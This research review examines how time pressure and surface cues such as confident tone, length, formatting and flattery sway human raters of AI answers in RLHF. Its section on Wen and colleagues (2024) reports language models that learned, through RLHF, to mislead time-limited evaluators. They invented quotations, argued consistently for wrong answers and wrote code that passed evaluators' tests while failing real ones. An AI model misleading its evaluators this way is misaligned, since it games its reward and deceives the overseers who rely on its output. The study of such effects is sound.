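Price and Stone's third experiment, however, suggested that students who enjoyed thinking were more likely to prefer the overconfident adviser. The two studies may not conflict, because someone can enjoy thinking and still not question a first impression, but they make it hard to say which annotators would resist a confident tone. Both measured lasting differences between people, so they also can't show whether a reflective person in a hurry judges like an unreflective one.

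### Assertive and hedged AI answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied how the confidence of AI answers affects human ratings. They told language models to write in different styles, such as "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. Annotators recruited online, who couldn't see these instructions, marked errors in the resulting news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Other annotators gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate how many errors the answers contained.

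Annotators missed factual errors in general, but more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers counted fewer, apparently because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

More assertive answers also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues warn that the effect could run the other way, with good answers seeming more assertive to people because they are good.

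The cautious style got the lowest scores, but tone may not be the only reason. Models told to be cautious refused to answer 24% of the time, compared with 3.5% normally, and in an earlier part of the study refusals lowered overall scores more than any other fault. The finding about missed errors doesn't have this problem, because that comparison excluded refusals.

Technical language had a weaker effect. Annotators reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, although the researchers found fewer in the complex answers, so technical wording didn't seem to earn extra credit for accuracy. Ratneshwar and Chaiken's participants had likewise thought less of a source they couldn't follow. Complex answers tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.53, but annotators also tended to see them as more assertive, so the vocabulary may not have been the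 cause. These results give little reason to expect technical terms alone to raise a hurried annotator's ratings.

Asking for a separate accuracy score may not remove the influence of a cue. In another test, the researchers showed annotators an answer that belonged to a different question. The annotators marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though being off topic did not make its facts less accurate. Their poor overall impression had affected their judgement of accuracy, and a good impression might do the same.

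Hosking and colleagues varied how answers were worded but not how long raters had to read them. Their results show that a firm tone can hide errors from raters, but they don't show that time pressure makes this worse.

More recent work measures whether people act on confident answers. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions in both languages, each with only the opening of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's...". They could rely on the reply or look up the answer. Because the answer was missing, they could judge the reply only by its wording.

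Participants relied on replies with emphatic openings, such as "I'm certain it's...", about 65% of the time. The rate was 55% in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese. Participants relied less on replies that expressed doubt.

Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely on plain replies, such as "The answer is...", even more than on emphatic ones, which matches what Kaitlyn Zhou and others found in 2024. An AI system can therefore gain trust just by leaving out hedges, without sounding boastful. Annotators looking for overconfident answers could easily miss unhedged ones, since nothing in the wording stands out.

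Emphatic wording was a poor guide to accuracy in the models tested. Across five languages, emphatic answers to multiple-choice exam questions were wrong 15% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 49% of the time for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it was emphatic than when it wasn't, but the two Llama models were not. The researchers used 2024 models and prompted them to express certainty or doubt, so the results may not hold for newer models or for ordinary use.

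Rathi and colleagues estimate how often someone relies on a wrong emphatic answer by multiplying how often people trust emphatic answers by how often such answers are wrong. For GPT-4o in English, 66% times 11% gives about 7.5%. The calculation assumes that people trust wrong emphatic answers as readily as right ones. That is reasonable when they see only the opening words, but an annotator who can read the whole answer might spot the error.

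The effect of a hedge also depends on language. The same bilingual participants were more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation. If preference works like reliance, hedged answers should lose fewer votes among Japanese annotators, and developers shouldn't assume that cue weights measured in English apply in other languages.

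These participants weren't under time pressure either. The researchers gave a bonus to those who took longer than expected, to keep their pay at $16 an hour, whereas an Outlier worker who runs out of time may earn less or nothing. Participants also chose whether to rely on a reply or look up the answer, not which of two answers they preferred. The nearest link to preference is a 2023 suggestion by Zhou and colleagues that models sound too certain partly because they learned from online forums, where questions are often phrased confidently and answers hedged, and partly because people prefer answers that sound certain.

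### Agreeable answers and other people's questions

Chaiken (1980) found that a likable speaker swayed people who had little stake in an issue. In an AI answer, the closest equivalents are a pleasant tone and agreement with what the user already thinks. A likable speaker appeals to his own audience, but a reviewer on OpenAI's Project Lily reads prompts that other people wrote, so any flattery in the answer is aimed at someone else.

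Suppose a tenant writes, "I'm sure my landlord is breaking the law by selling. Am I right?" One answer praises her instincts and agrees that the sale is probably illegal. The other politely explains that landlords can usually sell. The tenant might well prefer the first answer because she enjoys being praised and agreed with. An annotator who has no quarrel with the landlord doesn't get that pleasure, so the agreement should have less direct influence on the annotator.

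She might still choose the first answer for other reasons, such as finding it more plausible because she thinks landlords get away with too much. Judging by Bago and colleagues' experiment with news headlines, a longer deadline wouldn't reduce that kind of bias.

An annotator may also imagine how the tenant would feel and choose the answer that would please the tenant. If the client wants helpful answers, that could look like doing the job well. An annotator who enjoys the flattery herself could make the same choice, but changing her mind would take different instructions. She needs to notice that she is being flattered, while the annotator choosing on the tenant's behalf needs to hear from the client that pleasing the user isn't the goal.

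Annotators may therefore be less swayed by flattery than users are, because they aren't the ones being flattered. But they may be more easily impressed by a confident or expert-sounding answer, because people tend to rely more on such cues when a question doesn't affect them. An annotator resembles the students who thought the exam was ten years away, while the tenant resembles those who expected to sit it. These predictions are inferences from experiments that varied how much people cared, not how much time they had.

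Researchers could separate these effects by having annotators rate answers to their own questions and to other people's. If annotators favored answers that agreed with the user's stated opinion more often on their own questions than on other people's, flattery would be affecting them directly. If they favored such answers just as often on other people's questions, including when they disagreed with the opinion, they would more likely be judging on the user's behalf or following what they took to be the client's preferences.

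### If the theories hold for annotators

In this section, only the experiments by Bago and colleagues and by Ratneshwar and Chaiken varied how much time people had, and neither examined the tone of a text. The claims below are inferred from the two theories and from experiments without a deadline.

Hurry might do more than strengthen the pull of a confident tone. It might decide whether that tone helps or hurts a wrong answer. In Sah and colleagues' study, confidence added 0.34 to an adviser's credibility when participants had no information about his accuracy, and cost him 0.59 when they knew he was wrong. Suppose an annotator has a probability q of noticing the mistake in answer B of the lease example. The average effect of B's firm tone would be:

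0.34 × (1 − q) − 0.59 × q

This is positive when q is below about 37%. B has six points, one of which is false. If she checks points at random and always recognises the false one when she checks it, her chance of catching it is 17% with one check, 33% with two and 50% with three. In the earlier calculation with two 500-word answers, she had time for one check under a five-minute limit and more than twenty under a fifteen-minute limit. B's firm tone would therefore help it under the five-minute limit and hurt it under the fifteen-minute one.

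The exact threshold is unreliable because the ratings came from students judging advisers who were right or wrong five times in a row, whereas an annotator judges a single answer. She may also check confident claims less often than hesitant ones, in which case a firm tone would hurt B only at a longer deadline. But if the effect of a confident tone does reverse with the deadline, developers would have a serious problem, because a study of unhurried annotators could find that they punish overconfidence while hurried annotators on the same project were rewarding it.

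Time pressure should also make it harder to tell a necessary hedge, such as the one in answer A, from an evasive one. A rater with no time to look up the law can see only that A is less definite than B. If she marks A down for that, the reward model trains on a comparison in which the more cautious and more accurate answer got the lower rating.

A direct test would use firm, plain and hedged versions of the same answers, with known errors in half of the answers, and would randomly assign annotators to short or long deadlines. If time pressure makes annotators rely more on confidence as a cue, firm versions should beat hedged ones by a wider margin under the short deadline, especially when the answer is wrong. If time pressure only makes annotators careless, the margin would narrow.

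## Longer answers with more arguments

An annotator can see that one answer is three times as long as the other before she reads a word, whereas she has to read at least a sentence to notice a confident tone. She may then rely on the rule of thumb that longer arguments are stronger. Headings, numbered points and bold type are as quick to spot as length.

Length is harder to study than tone because a longer answer often contains more information, and the extra content may be useful. A longer answer also takes more time to read, which matters when raters are timed.

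### Nine arguments or three

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo published an experiment on how people's response to the number and quality of arguments changes with involvement, meaning how much an issue matters to them. According to Wood and colleagues, readers who seemed to be using rules of thumb agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three, so the number of arguments was a cue for them.

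The ELM predicts that the number of arguments will matter to careful readers too, but for a different reason. Each extra argument gives them more to think about. Nine good arguments should produce more favourable thoughts than three, but nine poor ones should produce more objections, and the longer message may be less persuasive.

Suppose someone expands answer A in the lease example from three sentences to nine points, six of which are padding, such as advice to keep copies of letters. An annotator who skims may be impressed by the nine points, while one who reads them may prefer the original because six have nothing to do with whether the lease ends. If the six extra points had been useful, both annotators would have chosen the longer version, and we couldn't tell from their ratings which of them had read it.

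The effect of extra arguments may also depend on the subject of the question. Pozharliev (2025), in *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm‐Generated Content Effectiveness*, proposes that more arguments reassure people buying practical products but not people buying for enjoyment. If AI answers work the same way, extra arguments would help an answer about a lease more than a reply to someone who wants a funny poem.

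### When the speaker counted for more

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, analysed the opinions of 183 students who had read an interview with a university administrator. The administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to a trimester system. He gave either six arguments or two, after either praising or insulting undergraduates. All the students expected to come back and discuss one of the two topics. For some, it was the topic he had argued about, which gave them a reason to weigh what he said.

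The table shows how far the students' opinions moved towards his position on a 15-point scale.

| | Six arguments | Two arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to discuss the topic, likable speaker | 2.79 | 2.20 |
| Expected to discuss the topic, unlikable speaker | 3.28 | 0.48 |
| Didn't expect to discuss it, likable speaker | 3.16 | 1.98 |
| Didn't expect to discuss it, unlikable speaker | 1.41 | 0.95 |

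Students who expected to discuss the topic moved about 1.7 points further after six arguments than after two. For the other students the difference was about 0.8 points, which could easily have been chance. The likable speaker moved those students 1.4 points further than the unlikable one. The number of arguments clearly influenced only the students who expected a discussion, whereas in the 1984 study it influenced readers who were relying on shortcuts.

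In Chaiken's second experiment, 80 students at the University of Toronto read either five arguments for switching to trimesters from an unlikable administrator or one argument from a likable one. Students who believed the change was years away moved 4.68 points after the likable administrator's one argument and only 2.18 after the unlikable administrator's five. Among students who expected the change soon, those who read five arguments moved slightly further (3.73 points against 2.78), but that difference could be due to chance.

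The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Chaiken's first experiment, the uninvolved students also changed their opinions more after six arguments, and the effect of the number of arguments did not differ significantly between the groups. In the second, likability and number always changed together, so although a likable speaker outweighed four extra arguments, those arguments may still have had an effect.

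The ELM is consistent with both studies, because it allows the number of arguments to be a cue for one reader and content for another. But it doesn't specify which of two cues will have more influence when a reader could use either, so it wouldn't have predicted that likability would have more influence than the number of arguments in Chaiken's experiments.

The HSM gives a more specific explanation, which is that readers can use a rule only if it comes to mind. A speaker who has just insulted students brings to mind the rule that people agree with those they like, but nothing in the interview drew attention to its length. Chaiken had treated the number of arguments as part of a message's content, but Wood and colleagues report that by 1982 she had suggested readers could also use features such as length as shortcuts.

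If this explanation is right, length should be a stronger cue for annotators than it was for Chaiken's students. Each student read only one interview, so six arguments may not have seemed like many, whereas an annotator sees a long answer beside a short one. Annotators also have no speaker to like or dislike, apart from what the tone of each answer conveys.

Chaiken's results also suggest that even involved readers may rely on surface cues when a message is very short. Involved students who read only two arguments moved 2.20 points for the likable speaker and 0.48 for the unlikable one. In the second experiment, involved students who got one argument from a likable speaker were the most likely to say that they usually agree with people they like. Chaiken tentatively suggests that a single argument gave them too little to judge by. A conscientious annotator might likewise rely on the tone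 of a one-sentence reply, even with plenty of time.

### The same points in more words

Six arguments contain more information than two, so Chaiken's involved students may simply have responded to the information. Wood and colleagues separated length from information by writing a long and a short version of each argument, averaging about 160 and 77 words. Both versions made essentially the same point, and people in a pre-test rated them about equally strong and equally easy to understand.

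The 120 participants, psychology students in Milwaukee, read an interview with a biology graduate student who opposed preserving the environment. His three arguments were either all strong or all weak, and either all long or all short. A week or two earlier, the researchers had asked the participants to list facts they believed about preservation and things they had done about it. They used the length of these lists to divide the participants into three groups by how much they could recall.

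Among the participants who could recall least, the long interview moved opinions about 1.5 points further on a 15-point scale than the short one. Among those who could recall most, length made a difference of about 0.1 points, while strong arguments moved opinions about 1.1 points further than weak ones. Both theories predict this pattern for readers who lack the knowledge to test a claim. But the overall test of whether length mattered more to people with less knowledge wasn't statistically significant, and each combination of knowledge, length and argument strength had only 8 to 14 people.

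The participants' other answers make it less certain that padding wins votes, which the result seems to suggest because many annotators say they lack knowledge. Wood and colleagues also asked how strong and convincing the arguments were, how fairly they treated the evidence and how carefully the speaker had thought them out. Clients ask annotators questions much more like these than like one about preserving the environment. All three groups rated strong arguments far better than weak ones, and length had no significant effect on these ratings. The least knowledgeable readers rated strong arguments at about 10.5 out of 15 and weak ones at about 6.4, even though strength hardly affected their opinions.

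If annotators are like these readers, length could change what they believe about leases without making them think the longer answer is better. But the strong and weak arguments in the experiment were easy to tell apart. The strong ones relied on sources such as the *Wall Street Journal* and the weak ones on sources such as a friend's father. AI answers seldom differ this visibly, so length might have more influence when annotators compare them.

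Participants did rate the speaker as more expert when he spoke at length, by about 0.9 points on a 15-point scale. Unexpectedly, the gap was largest among people who could recall most about the subject, at about 2.2 points, and close to zero among those who could recall least. That difference between the groups could be chance, but it gives no support to the idea that only ill-informed readers take length as a sign of expertise. If a client asks which answer sounds more authoritative, well-informed annotators might favour the longer one.

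### What a deadline does to a long answer

A deadline could make length count for more, because raters can see it at a glance, or for less, because longer answers take more time to read. Chaiken timed her students, without telling them, as they read an interview containing either two or six arguments. Those given six took longer to read it and recalled an average of 2.8 arguments, while those given two recalled 1.6. Readers of a longer message may remember more of its arguments but have a vaguer grasp of the whole.

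Suppose answer A has 150 words and answer B has 600. The annotator reads A first, at 238 words a minute, the speed used in the earlier reading-time calculation.

| Time allowed | What she can do | How B's extra length is likely to count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Read A and the first 88 words of B | As a cue: she can see that B is long but doesn't know what it says |
| 3 minutes | Read A and all but the last 36 words of B | As content that she has to take on trust |
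| 15 minutes | Read both, with nearly 12 minutes left for checking | As content that she can check |

The three-minute case may be the most misleading for a developer. The annotator has read almost everything attentively, so she isn't relying on a shortcut. But she had no time to check B's additional claims, so she counts each one in B's favour unless it seems wrong to her.

Extra length can make an error harder to catch even when the annotator doesn't prefer long answers. Suppose an answer makes three claims, one of them false, and she has time to check only one, chosen at random. Her chance of catching the error is one in three. If the model adds three true claims, her chance falls to one in six. With fifteen minutes she could check every claim in either version, so the added claims wouldn't lower her chance of catching the error.

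The extra time needed to read the longer answer, B, hurts B only if it changes the annotator's opinion of B. Choosing B takes no longer than choosing A, and by the time she chooses, she has already done all the reading she is going to do. She might blame B for being tiresome, as people in Ratneshwar and Chaiken's pilot study blamed a source for descriptions they couldn't follow. Or she might prefer A because it is the only answer she has finished and understood.

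Whether an annotator can leave part of a long answer unread also depends on the task. If she only has to click on the better answer, she can take length as a sign of thoroughness and never reach the end. A reviewer on OpenAI's Project Lily has to write reasons for her scores, which is harder if she hasn't read the text, and she has more to assess in a 600-word answer. Length should therefore help an answer most when annotators have very little time, only have to click, and have no instructions about length. It is more likely to hurt when they have to work through the text or when the client wants concise answers.

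These predictions come from combining the theories with reading speeds. None of the experiments by Petty and Cacioppo, Chaiken, or Wood and colleagues gave readers a deadline.

### Length and layout in arena votes

The largest current measurements come from arenas, public websites where people put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Zilinskas works on Compar:IA. The votes are all in French, cover 116 models and exclude ties.

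They used the same kind of equation that developers use to fit reward models. It gives each AI model a rating and then adds a term for every measured difference in presentation between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)))

Here β is a model's rating, Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as the amount of bold type, and γ is how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The researchers measured each difference in standard deviations, so a Δ of 1 is a fairly typical gap between two answers.

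The γ for length resembles a cue weight, but a cue weight measures the effect of length among answers of equal quality. In this equation, β accounts only for the average quality of a model's answers. If a model's longer answers are also more complete, γ will include some of the effect of that extra quality.

The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were for each extra standard deviation of a feature. The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing.

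| Feature | On its own | Allowing for other formatting | Allowing for length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The last column uses a slightly smaller set of 127,092 votes. Most features lose much of their apparent effect from left to right because they tend to occur together. Lists are linked with winning when analysed alone, but the link that remains after controlling for everything else could be chance. A study that measured only lists would include the effects of bold type and length in its estimate for lists.

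An answer one standard deviation longer than the other had 8.3% higher odds of being chosen. If the two were otherwise equally likely to be chosen, annotators would choose the longer one 52% of the time, and a reward model fitted to such votes would score it about 0.08 points higher. In the invented example where annotators chose the longer answer 60% of the time, its lead was 0.4 points, about five times as large. A very long answer and a very short one could differ by several standard deviations, which would bring the lead closer to 0.4 if each standard deviation has the same effect.

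Variety of vocabulary was more strongly linked to winning than bold type was. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it by counting the different words in each 50-word stretch of an answer, and an extra standard deviation of variety went with 16.8% higher odds of winning. People can notice varied wording only by reading, so many voters were probably reading the answers to some extent. Varied wording could also be a sign of a better answer, and we can't tell from the votes whether the wording or the quality mattered.

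Bold type was much less strongly linked to winning when people had continued the conversation for several turns before voting, while the link between varied vocabulary and winning hardly changed. Both theories predict something like this if people who keep talking are more engaged. However, users choose whether to continue, and those who do may differ in other ways from those who stop, so the researchers treat the difference as descriptive.

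Voters showed no preference for the left or right answer, and the model labelled A won 49.94% of the time. The experiments on first impressions suggested that the first answer an annotator reads might have an advantage under time pressure. There was no such advantage in these votes, which people cast at their own pace.

### Leaderboards that adjust for style

Arenas rank models by votes, so a model could rise in the rankings through presentation. Studies from 2023 onwards, including an early one by Singhal and colleagues, linked preferences to features such as answer length and position, though the pattern depended on whether the judge was a person, a language model or a reward model. In 2024, Li and colleagues added length and formatting to the ranking model of LMArena, another arena. The ranking changed, but they couldn't tell whether they had removed a bias or a real sign of quality.

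Adjusting Compar:IA's ranking for formatting alone hardly changed the models' ratings overall; the ratings before and after had a correlation of 0.985. Some models still moved many places, so many must have had nearly equal ratings. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, fell from 3rd place to 24th, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for length and language as well, 36 of the 116 models moved by ten places or more. The models that fell furthest tended to use a lot of formatting.

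Individual votes were much less sensitive to presentation. The equation matched 63.5% of the votes with formatting included, and adding length and language raised this only to 64.2%. Heavy formatting can therefore give a model a much higher rank over many votes, even though it is a weak predictor of which answer will win any one comparison.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted ranking with outside tests of the models' abilities and found no evidence that it measured ability better than the original. If voters had been rewarding empty decoration, removing its effect should have brought the ranking closer to those tests. The comparison isn't decisive because a test of technical ability may not measure what French users want from an answer. They recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

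Compar:IA's voters aren't contractors working to an AET. They bring their own questions, so they may know and care more about the subject than annotators do, and rely less on length and layout. But annotators may have instructions to penalise padding. The arena's figures could therefore understate or overstate the effect of length and layout on paid ratings, so a developer can't assume that they apply there.

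### When the longer answer is better

Someone who asks whether a sale ends a lease may also need to know about the deposit, the new landlord's duties and how much notice to expect. An answer that covers these points is longer because it contains more useful information. Zilinskas and colleagues make the same point about their own figures, and warn that adjusting for length can remove a sign of quality along with any bias.

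Relying on length could improve a hurried annotator's ratings. Suppose the longer of two answers is better 65% of the time, and an annotator who skims both in a minute picks the better one 60% of the time. She would be right more often if she always chose the longer answer.

The drawback of following length is that it would change the pattern of her mistakes. When she skims, she sometimes wrongly picks the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one, but when she follows length, all her mistakes favor the longer one. She also always picks the longer of two equally good answers. A reward model trained on those choices would learn only that longer answers are better, which is wrong 35% of the time.

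Votes that people have already cast can't settle how much of the preference for length is a preference for quality, because nobody controlled which answers were long. A researcher can write the answers for the purpose. Starting from a correct three-point answer about the lease, she could produce three longer versions:

- The same three points in twice as many words, as in Wood and colleagues' interviews.
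- The three points plus three more that are correct and useful to the tenant.
- The three points plus three that are false or beside the point.

Annotators who read and check the answers should prefer the original to the wordier version, or be indifferent. They should prefer the version with useful additions to the original, and the original to the one with bad additions. If annotators with little time choose the longer text in all three cases, they are responding to length. If they choose it only when the additions are useful, they are mostly responding to content. The wordier version needs a pre-test to check that the extra words don't make the answer clearer, because they can, and then the researcher would be testing clarity.

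Layout is easier to isolate, because a researcher can show some annotators an answer with headings and bold type and others the same words in plain paragraphs. Even then, a preference for the formatted version might be sensible, since headings help users find the part they need.

Randomly assigning short and long deadlines would show how time pressure affects ratings. If time pressure makes length a stronger cue, the wordier version should beat the original by more under the short deadline. If the effort of reading matters more, the wordier version should do worse under the short deadline than under the long one. Someone other than the annotators, such as a housing lawyer, has to decide in advance which added points are correct and useful.

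## What studies of annotators show about speed and judgement

Researchers have timed preference annotators, tracked their eyes and asked them to judge the same pair twice. But no published study appears to have randomly assigned some annotators less time and measured whether a surface cue then influenced their judgements more. Nor does anyone appear to have applied the ELM or the HSM to preference annotation.

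*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) comes closest to the theory in this report. It examines RLHF through procedural rhetoric, the study of how rules and processes persuade people, and notes that unclear instructions can bias feedback in a consistent direction.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports the closest experiment on time, which varied how long people had for a task and when they could use a chatbot. People with enough time were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of their sources. Within that group, those who had the chatbot throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, against 44.3% for those without one, though the researchers urge caution about differences this small. Participants did not compare AI answers, so the experiment shows that time helps people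 judge content, but not that hurry makes them rely more on surface cues.

### Labellers and copied sentences

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model to summarise news articles and online posts, using paid labellers' preferences as the reward. The model became what they called a "smart copier", which mostly lifted sentences from the original. The labellers liked its summaries, but the researchers thought the model might be exploiting labellers' reliance on simple heuristics. For example, a copied sentence seldom misstates the article, so a labeller could take copying as a sign of accuracy without asking whether the summary covered the main point.

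Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between what the researchers wanted and what the labellers rewarded. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the next OpenAI team, Stiennon and colleagues, responded by working closely with their labellers and checking how often labellers and researchers chose the same summary. Labellers and researchers agreed 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and the difference between 77% and 73% could be due to chance.

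Agreement ranged from about 65% to about 85%, depending on the difficulty of the comparison and the skill of the labeller. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time. Discussing examples seems to align people's judgements, but it could align them on a shortcut as easily as on quality. If researchers and labellers both favoured longer summaries, for example, they would agree more often. The 77% agreement rate is therefore evidence that the labellers were doing what the researchers wanted, but we can learn little from it about how much weight they gave to surface cues.

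Stiennon and colleagues also found that comparisons labellers felt unsure about were less useful for training a reward model than confident ones, but still worth including. Unsure choices evidently contain some information, and many hurried ones may too.

### Three minutes for a 5,000-token passage

The most relevant study of people judging AI output under a time limit is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It used two tasks to test whether RLHF teaches models to convince people of wrong answers.

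In the first task, 35 evaluators hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, 10 students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had 250 questions for each task and knew the right answers. They paid more for correct judgements. Evaluators received $3 for a correct judgement about a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one.

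The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take nearly 16 minutes to read at 238 words a minute. In three minutes, an evaluator could search for the relevant part, but she could read less than a fifth of the passage, even if she spent no time on the question or the argument.

Evaluators judged each model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version they were seeing. The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One had learned from earlier judges of similar arguments, who had no time limit, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a platform much like Compar:IA. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

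| Setup | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before and after | Rise in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from untimed judgements | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, reward from arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The models barely became more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first setup, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

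Wen's evaluators were trying. Those reading passages used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The programmers took slightly longer over the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. They resemble the conscientious annotator with 90 seconds, who, according to the HSM, should run out of time feeling less sure than she wants to be. But after training, the evaluators marked more of the wrong answers to questions as correct with 100% confidence. A persuasive argument can evidently make a reader as sure as she wants to be without help from the passage.

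Some of what misled the evaluators looks like the expert-sounding detail discussed earlier. In one case the trained model invented a quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. In other cases it argued for a wrong answer without contradicting itself, whereas the untrained model often began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Looking for contradictions is a sensible quick check, but training had made it less useful.

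The same thing happened in programming. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead, which its wrong programs tended to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

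These results don't isolate the effect of time pressure, because evaluators had three minutes for both the untrained and the trained model. The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% therefore measures the effect of training. With an hour to read the passage, evaluators might have caught nearly all the errors from both models, or they might still have approved more of the trained model's errors. Finding out would require a group with more time.

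The study also gives some evidence that hurried ratings don't explain the training effect. Approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points when the reward model was trained on untimed judgements and by 23.5 points when it was trained on arena votes, which Wen and colleagues say were often made in about a minute. The increases were similar, although the two reward models also differed in other ways.

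### Faults in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the effect came from errors in how Wen and colleagues set up the training. They had planned to build on the work, and while rerunning it they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

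They traced this to the training software, which cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the originals, and it judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model had even less information, because it received the question, the two answers and the argument but no story. It could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was right. A model trained under those conditions can't learn to be accurate and can learn little except persuasion. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

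Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three setups, the one based on arena votes, with full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1 in place of Llama 2) and an instruction to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. To see how much the missing text mattered, they put the two main faults back and kept the other changes. The model again learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the cut-off stories explain why the model didn't get better at the task, and the older model or the prompting explains some of the rest.

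They did not rerun the programming task or the setup based on untimed judgements, and they did not repeat the study with human evaluators. A single run took eight high-end processors about three days, which was near the limit of their budget. They do not dispute that training on human approval gives models a reason to mislead people, but they doubt that this study shows how strong this effect is in ordinary practice.

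Wen and colleagues replied that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose. They argued that real supervisors don't have time to check a long article for every answer. That fairly describes some annotation work, but it means that withholding the story built an assumption of hurried supervisors into the training. The original paper doesn't mention this assumption, and Chandna and colleagues' objection on that point seems right.

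The critique matters less for the question of speed and judgement than for the question of training, because real people read the arguments under a three-minute limit, however the models learned to make them. They approved 41–47% of the wrong answers to questions before the models went through RLHF and 65–70% afterwards. This is good evidence that motivated readers with a short deadline accept many wrong answers, and accept more when the arguments are better made. The figures may overstate how persuasive a company's models would be if its training setup were sound.

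### Annotators who worked at their own speed

Some researchers record how long annotators take without setting a limit. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) asked seven English and psychology students to compare 60 pairs of AI-written short stories of about 500 words each. For every pair, they answered six questions, including which story they preferred overall. The students' individual median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds.

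The fastest annotator must have been skimming or reading very quickly. Reading two 500-word stories in 108 seconds requires more than 550 words a minute, over twice the ordinary rate, and leaves no time for the questions. The researchers kept her data because she was a trained reader who worked at a steady pace, and because removing her changed the results by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points. Removing some of the slower annotators changed them by as much as 4.1 points.

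That second reason is weaker than it looks, because a careless annotator would easily pass the check, which detects unusual tastes. Removing one of seven annotators moves the average by a sixth of the gap between her rate and the group's. The group preferred the stories by "reasoning" models 55.2% of the time. An annotator who clicked at random would have chosen them about 50% of the time, so removing her would have moved the result by less than 1 point. The 4.1-point change is what removing an annotator who chose the reasoning models' stories 80% of the time would produce.

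Pairs of the seven annotators preferred the same story 51.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers think this reflects real differences in taste, since each annotator seemed to weigh the same qualities consistently. Another version of the paper is more cautious and says that the checks reduce the worry about careless annotation but don't remove it.

In Burleigh (2026), *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, three experts at the education charity Khan Academy judged whether students' conversations with a chatbot met set criteria for understanding mathematics. Their typical times were between 2.6 and 6.5 seconds, yet all three agreed on 90% of the 2,100 decisions. The story readers spent minutes and didn't agree. The difference was mostly in the task, since the mathematics experts had a specific criterion to apply, while the readers had to say which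 of two competent stories was deeper.

In Burleigh's data, slower decisions were less reliable. Experts took nearly a standard deviation longer on decisions where they split two to one, after he adjusted for each person's usual pace. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, tracked mouse movements during preference annotation to see what annotators read, skimmed or reread. They also found that long reading times went with lower agreement between annotators, but rereading went with higher agreement. Annotators reread an answer in about half of the comparisons, most often the one they ended up choosing, and rarely reread the prompt.

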